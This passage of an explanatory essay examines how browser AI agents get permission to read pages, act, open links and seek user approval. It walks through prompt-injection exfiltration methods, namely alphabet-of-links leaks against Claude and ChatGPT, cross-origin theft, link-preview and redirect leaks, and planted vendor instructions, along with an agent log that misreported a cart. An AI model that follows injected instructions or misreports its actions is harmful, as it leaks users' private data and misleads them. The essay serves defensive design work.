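Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers keep a reliable record of where each piece of information came from. With such a record, a browser could tell the user's words from the hotel's, though it would need the site's help to tell the hotel's text from a guest's on the same page. The browser could also record whether each passage had ever scrolled into view. Before booking, the agent could then mention that the cancellation terms were in a part of the page the user had not reached. This would stop the agent from assuming, because a tab was open, that the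 user had understood its contents, though it would not show that the user had understood the passages that were in view.

### Permission to read and permission to act

When a user shares a page and asks a question about it, they probably want an answer. Whether the agent may also act in that tab is a separate question, and it matters more when the user is logged in. In a webmail tab, an agent asked to find a contact's address could also send, delete or forward messages under the user's name.

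How much sharing reveals about the user's wishes depends on a ratio:

P(tab shared, given that the user wants action) ÷ P(tab shared, given that the user wants only an answer)

The further this ratio is from 1, the more the system can learn from the fact that a user shared the tab. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of users who want action share the tab, as do 80% of those who want only an answer. The ratio is then 1.125. If one request in ten calls for action, learning that the user shared the tab raises the probability that they want action from 10% to about 11%. If the browser shares the current tab in every new chat, the ratio is exactly 1, so the system learns nothing from sharing and has to look for evidence in the request itself.

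Google's *Go Live with Gemini in Chrome* lists "Share current tab by default" and "Let Gemini browse for you" as separate permissions. The second turns on auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites. One example in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is finding and booking travel accommodation. Google calls the feature experimental and tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions. Having two separate settings is better than having one, but both are general. Turning on auto browse in March is little evidence that the user wants to buy a particular room in June, which is why Chrome also tries to pause before purchases and messages.

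Separating permission to read from permission to act also limits what an attacker can do. In guidance for users, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner place Edge among the browsers with stronger security properties, alongside Brave and Firefox. Edge's Copilot read other tabs freely, but it could not enter text on a page even when the user asked it to. A malicious page might mislead Copilot, but would have trouble using it to submit a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which can run code inside any web page because Anthropic built it as an extension with access to every site.

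The danger grows when an agent can both read across origins and act. The same-origin policy normally prevents an advertisement in a frame from reading the page around it. An agent that can see both can copy information from one to the other if it obeys instructions in the advertisement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this theft in both directions with Atlas in Agent Mode. They found that Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had the capabilities the attack needs. They conclude that, with such an agent, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

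The experimenters deliberately used simple injections, and the other three agents did not follow them. In the basic test, they told each agent to do what the page instructed, which is more help than an attacker usually gets. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete, working injection attack. The experiment therefore does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed, but it does show what one successful injection could reach. That reach is what matters when judging a boundary, because a boundary is meant to limit the damage when the model fails.

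Logging the agent out would reduce that damage. In Atlas, Agent Mode could load pages without the user's cookies, and the user had to switch it to a logged-in state before it could access their accounts. That switch is a clearer sign of permission than an open tab, but the setting persisted, so if someone turned it on to book the hotel, it would still be on for the next task, which might be reading a stranger's blog. The W3C suggestion of confirming access at the start of each task would avoid this.

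### When the website refuses

Even if the user clearly wants the agent to act in a tab, the website's owner may not want it to. The most prominent dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent can shop on Amazon in a customer's account.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Much of the dispute concerns the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block it. In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that customers might miss important product information. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools and has an interest in customers visiting its pages in person, but the complaint about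 missing information is plausible because a person who leaves the page to an agent sees only what the agent passes on.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A central question, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), was whether the user's consent was enough or the website's terms prevailed. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit appeals court had similarly held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform could revoke a third party's access even though users had shared their login details with that party.

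The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Circuit Judge Smith (2026) treats the agent as a tool and holds that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's browser and send back instructions, but on the evidence before the court they do not enter Amazon's servers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an agent.

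The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to decide whose authorization counts, the user's or the site's. Smith also limits the ruling to the facts in the record, leaves other legal claims open, and notes that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next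 day. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorized agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use and that customers have agreed to those conditions.

This argument fits the appeals court's reasoning fairly well. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user's own agreement with Amazon matters more. Someone who tells an agent to shop there may be authorizing something they have promised not to do, probably without having read the terms. The contract claim has yet to succeed in court, and a breach of terms is much less serious than a computer crime. But an open, logged-in tab does not settle whether the agent may act, because the website gave the customer that login on conditions.

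A browser could get policies for its agent from the website. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss ceLLMate, a research system that makes browser agents follow such policies. They point out that it depends on the policies being correct and gives web developers more work. It would also give the website some control over an agent that is supposed to serve the user. A hotel might reasonably forbid agents from changing account passwords, but it could use the same mechanism to forbid them from comparing its rates with another hotel's.

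## Links the user was shown or typed

Limiting an agent to certain sites does not settle whether it may open a particular web address, such as the voucher link in the hotel's confirmation email. Most of the rules that current agents enforce depend on URL provenance rather than on whether the link was on the user's screen. URL provenance is the record of whether a web address came from the user, a search result, a fetched page or the model itself.

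### Opening an address sends information

To open a page, the agent's software sends the address to the site's server, which commonly records it in a log. The part after the domain name can hold almost any text, including a guest's name or a login code, and whoever runs the server can read it in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers use indirect prompt injection to get the model to request an address on their own site with private data added to it. This can happen in the background, for instance when the software loads an image, and the model's answer in the chat may look normal.

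An agent with access to more information can leak more of it. *Takedown* (2025), which analyses attacks on coding agents, found that one agent's built-in fetch tool did not need the user's approval. The agent's context also included the contents of the user's open files by default, so an attacker could get the tool to send them out. Opening a file to work on it does not suggest that the user wants to share it.

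Opening an address can also change something on the server. Some links in emails cancel a booking or confirm a subscription as soon as anyone follows them.

### Four rules for choosing addresses

Anthropic offers a web fetch tool to developers who build applications on its Claude models. The tool opens only addresses that are already in the conversation. The June 2026 text of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a check that works roughly like this:

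1. Claude proposes an address.
2. The software looks for it in the user's messages, in the results of tools that the developer's application runs, and in the results of earlier web searches and fetches.
3. If the address is there and is no longer than 250 characters, the software fetches the page. Otherwise, Claude gets an error.

This is meant to prevent Claude from writing private data into an address and then opening it. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

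OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT relies on the public web instead:

1. A crawler, which is a program that visits public pages and records their addresses, builds an index without access to any user's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If it is there, the agent loads it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user, who can then open the link.

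An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. Here, OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through the address itself. The page could still be misleading or contain instructions aimed at the agent. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, addresses that the user types in a message also appear to count as safe for the session.

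Chrome requires any address that Gemini writes itself to be known and public. This should keep Gemini from putting private data into the address, provided that Chrome checks the whole address. If Chrome checked only the domain, Gemini could still add anything after it.

The oldest approach is a list of domains. A developer or organization decides in advance which domains the agent may or may not use, and the software checks each address against the list. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and warns about lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in a copy of Amazon's domain name. A list of permitted domains prevents the agent from sending a request directly to any other domain, however the address got into the conversation, but it does not limit what the agent sends to the domains on the list. According to Embrace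 The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, an attacker needs only a permitted site that accepts data in an address and lets the attacker see what it received.

| Rule | What the software tests | Would the agent open the voucher link? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web fetch tool | Whether the address is in the conversation, typed by the user or not | It depends on how the application reads the email |
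| OpenAI's public index | Whether the public web contains the address, or the user entered it | Only if the user enters the address or accepts a warning |
| Chrome's limit on Gemini's own addresses | Whether the public web contains the address | The limit does not apply, because the hotel wrote the link; the origin sets still do |
| Domain list | Whether someone has approved the domain in advance | Yes, if the hotel's domain is on the list |

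None of these rules depends on whether the user saw the address. That is reasonable for preventing leaks, because an address can carry a login code to an attacker whether or not the user saw it. But it means a permitted fetch is poor evidence that the user wanted the page.

### How addresses get into a conversation

Typing out an address is a deliberate choice, but much of what reaches a model as a user message is less deliberate. If the user pastes in a long email and asks for a summary, the user message contains every address in the email's text, including those in the footer, which the user may not have read.

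Users have even less control over tool results, which an application may never display. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation as of autumn 2026, gives more detail than the June text. Results from tools that the developer's application runs count as a source of addresses by default, but results from Anthropic's own connector for outside services do not. So Claude may open the voucher link if the hotel's email arrives through the application's own mail tool, but not if the same email arrives through the connector, even though the user sees no difference.

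Tools can also return text that Claude wrote. If an application has a tool that runs Claude's code, Claude could write code that prints an address, and that address would then count as a tool result. This gets around the ban on addresses that Claude makes up. Since June, Anthropic has documented a setting called "url_sources" that lets developers exclude particular tools or turn off a whole category of sources. The fetch tool now also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless it also appears in the developer's standing instructions or the text of a user's message.

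#### The loophole in fetched pages

In its chat application, Claude could also open any link on a page it had already fetched, even if an attacker had written the page. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this. Paul built a site that posed as a login procedure for AI assistants. Each page contained links for the letters of the alphabet, and the site led Claude to spell out what it remembered about the user by following the link for one letter after another. The site showed this content only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

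Paul got the user's name, home city and employer. Claude never made up an address, so it followed the rule throughout. The attacker's site had put the addresses into the conversation, and the user had not chosen any of them.

According to Willison, Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It has since fixed the problem by preventing the fetch tool from opening links that appear only in pages the tool fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account. As a result of the fix, Claude can no longer follow a link from a hotel's front page to its cancellation policy unless the policy's address also appears in a search result or the user provides it.

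Anthropic's products for developers seem to have kept the older behaviour. In the autumn documentation, the default is still to accept links from fetched pages, though a developer can use "url_sources" to accept only search results. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, got a provenance rule on 7 October 2026. It can now fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the session, but these include addresses in pages it fetched earlier. A developer whose agent handles private data should probably not rely on the defaults.

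### How much a choice of links can reveal

The same weakness had already appeared in ChatGPT. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, explains that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses before opening them. Radware's researcher got around this with an email that supplied a separate address for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT could then spell out private data by opening them in the right order. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, 81 days after it was first reported. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT has since opened links from emails only if they appear in a well-known public index or the user provided them in the chat.

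The amount that such a method can leak is easy to calculate. If an agent picks one of *N* permitted links and the attacker can see which, that fetch reveals up to log₂ *N* bits. Over *k* fetches there are *N*ᵏ possible sequences, so the total is at most:

leaked bits = *k* × log₂ *N*

With 36 links, one for each letter and digit, each fetch reveals about 5.2 bits, so twelve fetches reveal about 62. That is more than enough to send a 16-digit card number, which contains about 53 bits. A six-digit login code from the user's mailbox would take four fetches.

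These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model follows the scheme without mistakes and that the attacker can see the requests. For example, an attacker learns nothing from the model's choice among 36 newspaper articles unless they can read the newspapers' logs.

The provenance rules still help considerably. If the model could write its own web address, 200 letters and digits in a single request would carry about 1,034 bits. With 36 fixed links, the attacker would need 200 fetches to get the same amount of data, which takes longer and is easier to detect.

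OpenAI's index does not stop the leak entirely, because attackers can have public pages too. Embrace The Red points out that a larger website probably already has 36 pages in the index, and an attacker could use thousands. With 4,096 pages, each fetch could reveal 12 bits.

#### Limits, caches and repeat visits

Judging by the formula, limiting fetches works better than shortening the list of links. Halving the number of fetches halves the leak, while halving the number of links removes only one bit per fetch. Five fetches from 36 links reveal at most 26 bits, which is enough for the login code but not for the card number. Anthropic's tool lets developers limit the number of fetches, but it has no default limit. Any limit they set applies to a single turn, so an attacker who can continue over several turns gets a new allowance each time.

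Embrace The Red suggests that the system could either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and use it for later requests, or forbid a second visit to the same address in one session. Either measure would disrupt a simple alphabet of links, in which each letter has its own link. The agent could not spell "Anna", for example, because the attacker would never see the second "n" or the second "a".

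A cleverer attacker would lose much less. Twelve fetches from 36 links can reveal about 59 bits without repeats, compared with 62 when repeats are allowed. If the order of the requests is also unreliable, the maximum falls to about 30. Radware's method avoided both problems by giving each character a separate address for each position in the message. A twelve-character message needs 432 addresses this way, but the agent never has to visit one twice and the order of arrival doesn't matter. Paul's site got a similar result by generating new links on every page. Caching and bans on repeat visits therefore make an attack harder to prepare, especially if every address must already be in a public index, but they do not set a low limit on what it can leak.

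Preventing the attacker from seeing the requests at all is more effective. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting for people at particular risk, such as executives. It restricts browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker learns nothing from the agent's choice of page. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that planted instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI as warning that data may still leak through connected apps. The setting also makes the agent much less useful, because a cached page cannot reliably show whether the hotel still has a room.

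### Link text, redirects and previews

Even a user who has looked closely at a link may not have seen its address. The hotel's email might display the words "View your voucher", while the address stays hidden unless the user hovers over the link or opens it. The sender chooses both, and the visible text can even be one web address while the link leads to another. If the user tells the agent to "open the voucher link", they are identifying the link by its visible text, and they have probably never read the address the agent then opens.

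The address may not be the final destination either, because many sites automatically redirect visitors to another address. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted domains. If the software checks only the first domain, an attacker can route a request through a trusted site, and any private data in the address may go with it. Checking every address in the chain solves this. According to Anthropic's release notes, Managed Agents have since 20 October 2026 also applied domain restrictions to addresses reached by a redirect.

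Redirects leak less data when the system requires an exact match with a public address. The model cannot add data to that address, so the redirect can pass on only information the site already has, including which link the agent chose. But the agent may still end up on a page that neither the user nor the crawler has seen.

A trusted server can also pass data on by fetching a page itself. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The user's browser was allowed to contact a Microsoft link-preview service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A check against a domain list would have covered only the request to Microsoft.

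Link previews cause a similar problem in chat applications. When a message contains a link, Slack or Telegram may open it to display a title and a picture. PromptArmor, a security company, describes an attack in which planted text gets an agent to send the user a link with private data in the address. Normally the user would have to click the link to send the data, but the preview sends the request as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent, was vulnerable to this attack by default when people used it through Telegram.

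Rules for the agent's fetch tool do not help here, because the agent only wrote a message and the chat application made the request. Developers also have to check the links in an agent's messages, or turn off previews. Willison (2024) had already warned about this and passed on advice from the researcher Johann Rehberger that applications posting to Slack can disable previews for their own messages. This is perhaps the clearest case where showing the user something cannot count as permission, because the data may already have been sent by the time the link appears.

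### The "Check this link is safe" dialog

When ChatGPT cannot find an address in the public index, the user may see a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". It warns that OpenAI has not verified the link and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. It also shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. This improves on a background request because nothing happens until the user responds.

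The title, however, requires the user to work out whether the address contains private information and whether the recipient should have it, which they can rarely do. A long string of letters and digits at the end of the voucher address could be a booking reference or an encoded login code, and the two can look the same. In an attack like ZombieAgent, a single address may contain nothing suspicious, because the information is in the sequence of links. To judge the recipient, the user has to read the domain name correctly, which many people find difficult.

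The dialog is also likely to appear for many harmless links. The hotel created the voucher address for one guest, so a public index probably does not contain it. The same is true of parcel tracking pages, private documents and online tickets, which are the kinds of links people ask an agent to open. The warning would be accurate, since the voucher address may well include the booking number, but the hotel already has that number. OpenAI objects to strict domain lists partly because frequent false alarms teach people to click without thinking, and its own rule risks the same effect whenever the agent works with personal links.

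Provenance could make the dialog more useful. The system may have a record that the address came unaltered from the hotel's email and leads to the site where the user made the booking. If the dialog showed this, the user would only have to decide whether they want the voucher, which they can judge. If the model had made up an address containing text from the user's mailbox, blocking it would be better than asking. In cases between these, such as an unaltered link from a stranger's email, the system has to ask because it has too little information to decide. A click on "open" then shows that the user wanted to see the page, but it is weak evidence that they agreed to send whatever the address contained.

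## What a preview must show for an approval to mean anything

A user who clicks "open" in a link dialog often can't assess what they're agreeing to. A preview of a pending action can inform them better by describing the effect in terms they care about, such as the price and cancellation terms. How much the user's "Confirm" means then depends on who wrote the description and whether it includes the fact that would have made the user refuse.

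### When agents stop to ask

Parker lists three situations in which Chrome's agent pauses for the user:

- It is about to open a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information.
- Chrome is about to sign in to a site with a saved password. The model itself has no direct access to the password.
- The agent is about to make a purchase or payment, send a message or do something else with real consequences. It then either gets permission or asks the user to complete the step.

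The first check compares an address with a fixed list. The third is less certain because the software has to recognize that an action is consequential, and Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". In the hotel example, the user is already logged in to both sites and neither is an obvious candidate for the list, so the payment and the email to Ana probably both depend on the third check.

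If Chrome asks the user to make the payment themselves, it is clear who pressed the button. But the user then relies on the hotel's payment page for a summary of the booking, and the hotel decides how prominently to display the word "non-refundable".

When Michael and Roesner tested OpenAI's desktop agent Codex in mid-2026, it asked the user for approval by default. The user could turn on automatic review, which let a language model decide instead, but only for all the tools in a session at once. A user who turned it on to avoid approving routine file edits would also lose the prompts for riskier tools.

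According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, refused some high-risk tasks, and required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. This supervision is more demanding than reading a preview because the user has to spot a mistake while the agent is making it.

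### Who writes the description

The text in an approval prompt for a booking can come from three sources. The agent may write a summary, such as "Book the double room and send Ana the details". The software around the agent can record the action it is about to carry out, including the website, the recipient and any attachment. The hotel supplies the price and the cancellation terms.

The agent's summary is the weakest of these as evidence, because the model that wrote it also chose the action. If the model misread the page, the same mistake is likely to appear in both the summary and the action. An attacker who has taken control of the model through the guest review can also influence both. Asking the agent whether its summary is accurate doesn't help, since the answer comes from the same model.

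A summary can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a browser. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A preview built from the cart itself would have shown that an item was missing.

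A record made by the surrounding software does not depend on the model's honesty or accuracy. If the agent's summary mentions Ana but the mail tool is about to send to another address, the record contains the other address. This works well for tools with defined fields, such as a recipient and an attachment. It works less well for a browser agent, whose next action may be a click on a button labelled "Continue". The record can show the click without showing that it buys a non-refundable room. (Prompts that show a programmer a command but not its effect have the same weakness.) To show the purchase, software has to work out the effect from the page, and if a language model does this, the preview again depends partly on a model's honesty and accuracy.

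### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

Even an exact record of the next action can leave out what matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user has an agent check supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, who may receive only summary totals.
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor. The note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
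3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to read invoices, write files and email the auditor, and the file name is ordinary. A preview could correctly list the tool, the file and the recipient without giving the user any reason to refuse. The action is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file and what the user said at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when the agent asks to send something to a prohibited recipient.

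The same thing could happen with Ana's email. Suppose the agent combines the booking and a private conversation from the user's mailbox into a file called trip.pdf. The prompt "Send trip.pdf to Ana?" would be accurate, and most users would probably say yes.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word and lists the exact file and recipient from the system's record. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect, which is that approving would send the auditor an attachment that comes from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

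### The experiment with four approval screens

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each participant decided on 12 requests from an agent, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence.

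| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

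Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the chronological log than with the conventional prompt, and a further 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which reorganizes the same facts as the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the second drop at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval includes zero, so the ledger may be no better than the log. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, these figures imply about a 90% chance that the ledger helps.

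The results also indicate how much an approval reveals about the request. As with shared tabs, the relevant figure is a ratio:

P(approved, given that the request is legitimate) ÷ P(approved, given that it is unsafe)

With the conventional prompt, people were only about 1.7 times as likely to approve a request when the agent was doing what the user wanted as when it wasn't (91.7 ÷ 55.0). The ratio was 2.7 for the log and 3.5 for the ledger. Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the requests they should have refused.

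Better information took more time and effort. People took about twice as long to decide with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, though about five seconds less than with the log. Workload, measured with a standard questionnaire, was about the same for the ledger and the log, and much higher for both than for the conventional prompt. People also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed. The difference between the log and the ledger was small (an adjusted 1.7 points), but the interval is wide, from 10.9 points fewer approvals to 7.5 more.

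The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files, although 30 decisions per screen are too few to be sure.

The study has other weaknesses. It had only 20 participants per screen, who were unpaid and came from social media communities. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis (publicly commit to it before seeing the data), and they describe it as exploratory.

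Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than an ordinary user would see. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the ledger, they would stop seven or eight of the unsafe requests but also refuse about 140 legitimate ones. In practice, people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably become less suspicious and approve more requests, including unsafe ones.

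### Tracing where a file came from

The ledger needs a reliable way to find out that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. It uses a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually did and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent makes a new file from several inputs, the monitor applies this rule:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

A file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it, even inputs the agent copied nothing from. Renaming the file or passing it through another program does not remove that ancestry, as long as the monitor records each step.

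A file's ancestry isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because the summary totals also come from the raw rows. If the monitor blocked every file with raw rows in its history, it would block the file the user asked for. So it also has to check how the agent produced the file, since the agent is allowed to add up the rows but not to copy them.

Before a consequential action, the monitor checks whether its record of the relevant history is complete. If not, it returns "unknown". If the record is complete, it returns "violation" when the action would break the user's rules and "allowed" otherwise. Checking completeness first keeps the monitor from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

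Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one setting the system approved every request, and in the other it blocked both violations and unknowns. Blocking reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 of 120 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen, though each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Blocking achieved a much larger gain than any of the approval screens and required none of the user's attention.

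A separate test used 120 unsafe requests and 120 legitimate ones. The monitor flagged 107 of the unsafe requests, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five legitimate requests. Without the ancestry links, it caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Without the user's own rules, it caught only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for the user's specific prohibitions.

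The monitor caught fewer of the cumulative violations, 51 of 80, when its records had gaps, and blocking every unknown then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Records with gaps may be more realistic for a browser agent, because much of what follows a click happens on a website's servers, where the browser cannot record it.

The approval experiment assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In real use, the screen would not show a violation that the monitor had missed, and nobody has yet tested whether users would notice a wrong or incomplete statement. Hossain and colleagues recognize this risk and propose testing it next.

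### Clearer records and false confidence

There is some evidence that a clearer display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

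The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the types of summary, but people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked for a price on the right website without showing that it read the wrong price.

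For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. They found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 using the ordinary display, though the interval for this effect only just excludes zero.

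The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. Participants were checking a neater version of the agent's claims, and the neatness may have made the claims more convincing.

Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. The ledger's facts came from a system record rather than the agent, which might explain the difference. But these participants approved actions in advance, while those in the Magentic-UI studies checked finished answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

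### Approving a whole plan

Some agents show the user a plan and then carry it out without asking about each step. This spares the user many interruptions and lets them correct a misunderstanding before work begins. For the hotel request, the plan might be to choose a room, pay for it and email Ana. A user could approve all of that and still be surprised by the rate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues more generally that someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of an action.

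*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval with 248 people and a simulated assistant for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws, and 79% to 97% of the participants who could not edit plans trusted each flawed one. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, partly because some people spoiled correct plans.

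In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it acted without checks, and in 22% or 23% when participants checked each action. That is still low, but it shows that checking individual steps can catch mistakes that do not appear in the plan. The agent used GPT-3.5, an already old model, so its success rates are out of date, but the finding that participants trusted plausible plans may be less dated.

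*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gave 16 developers a planning tool that marks the assumptions behind a plan and lets the user comment on each part. Reviewing and revising took 18 minutes on average with the tool, compared with 8 in the ordinary plan modes of current coding agents. With the tool, developers said they were more willing to let the agent go ahead, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. Their extra willingness may still have been justified, because they had asked for more tests and corrected more of the required behaviour.

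Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out the approved plans, which included requests added by developers. Of the added requests that the researchers could check, the agents followed 31 of 33 with the new tool and 11 of 18 with the ordinary modes. The two groups of requests differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but the results show that agents can leave parts of an approved plan undone. One agent passed every test for its task but left out the web and mobile changes in its plan.

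Users can approve both a plan and single actions within it. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at points during a task, rather than only at the end, reduced completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. A plan is a reasonable place to agree on the agent's goal and which sites it will use. The payment still needs its own preview, since the agent may not know the rate or the final price when it writes the plan.

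### Two previews of the hotel booking

A bad preview of the booking could look like this:

> I've found a lovely double room at your hotel and everything is ready. Shall I finish the booking and let Ana know?

The agent wrote the preview, which leaves out the price and the cancellation terms, and one button covers both a payment and an email. Even if every word of the preview is true, a user who presses "Continue" has agreed to very little that the system could later rely on.

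A good preview would cover only the payment and make clear where each fact came from:

| What the preview shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| You asked: "book the hotel in this tab and send Ana the confirmation" | The user's own words |
| Pay the hotel €240 in total for a double room, two nights | The hotel's checkout page, with its web address from the browser |
| Card ending in 4417 | The browser's record of the payment form |
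| Non-refundable: the hotel keeps the full €240 if you cancel | The hotel's terms, with a link to the passage |
| You did not choose a rate. A refundable room costs €285 | The agent's comparison, labelled as such |

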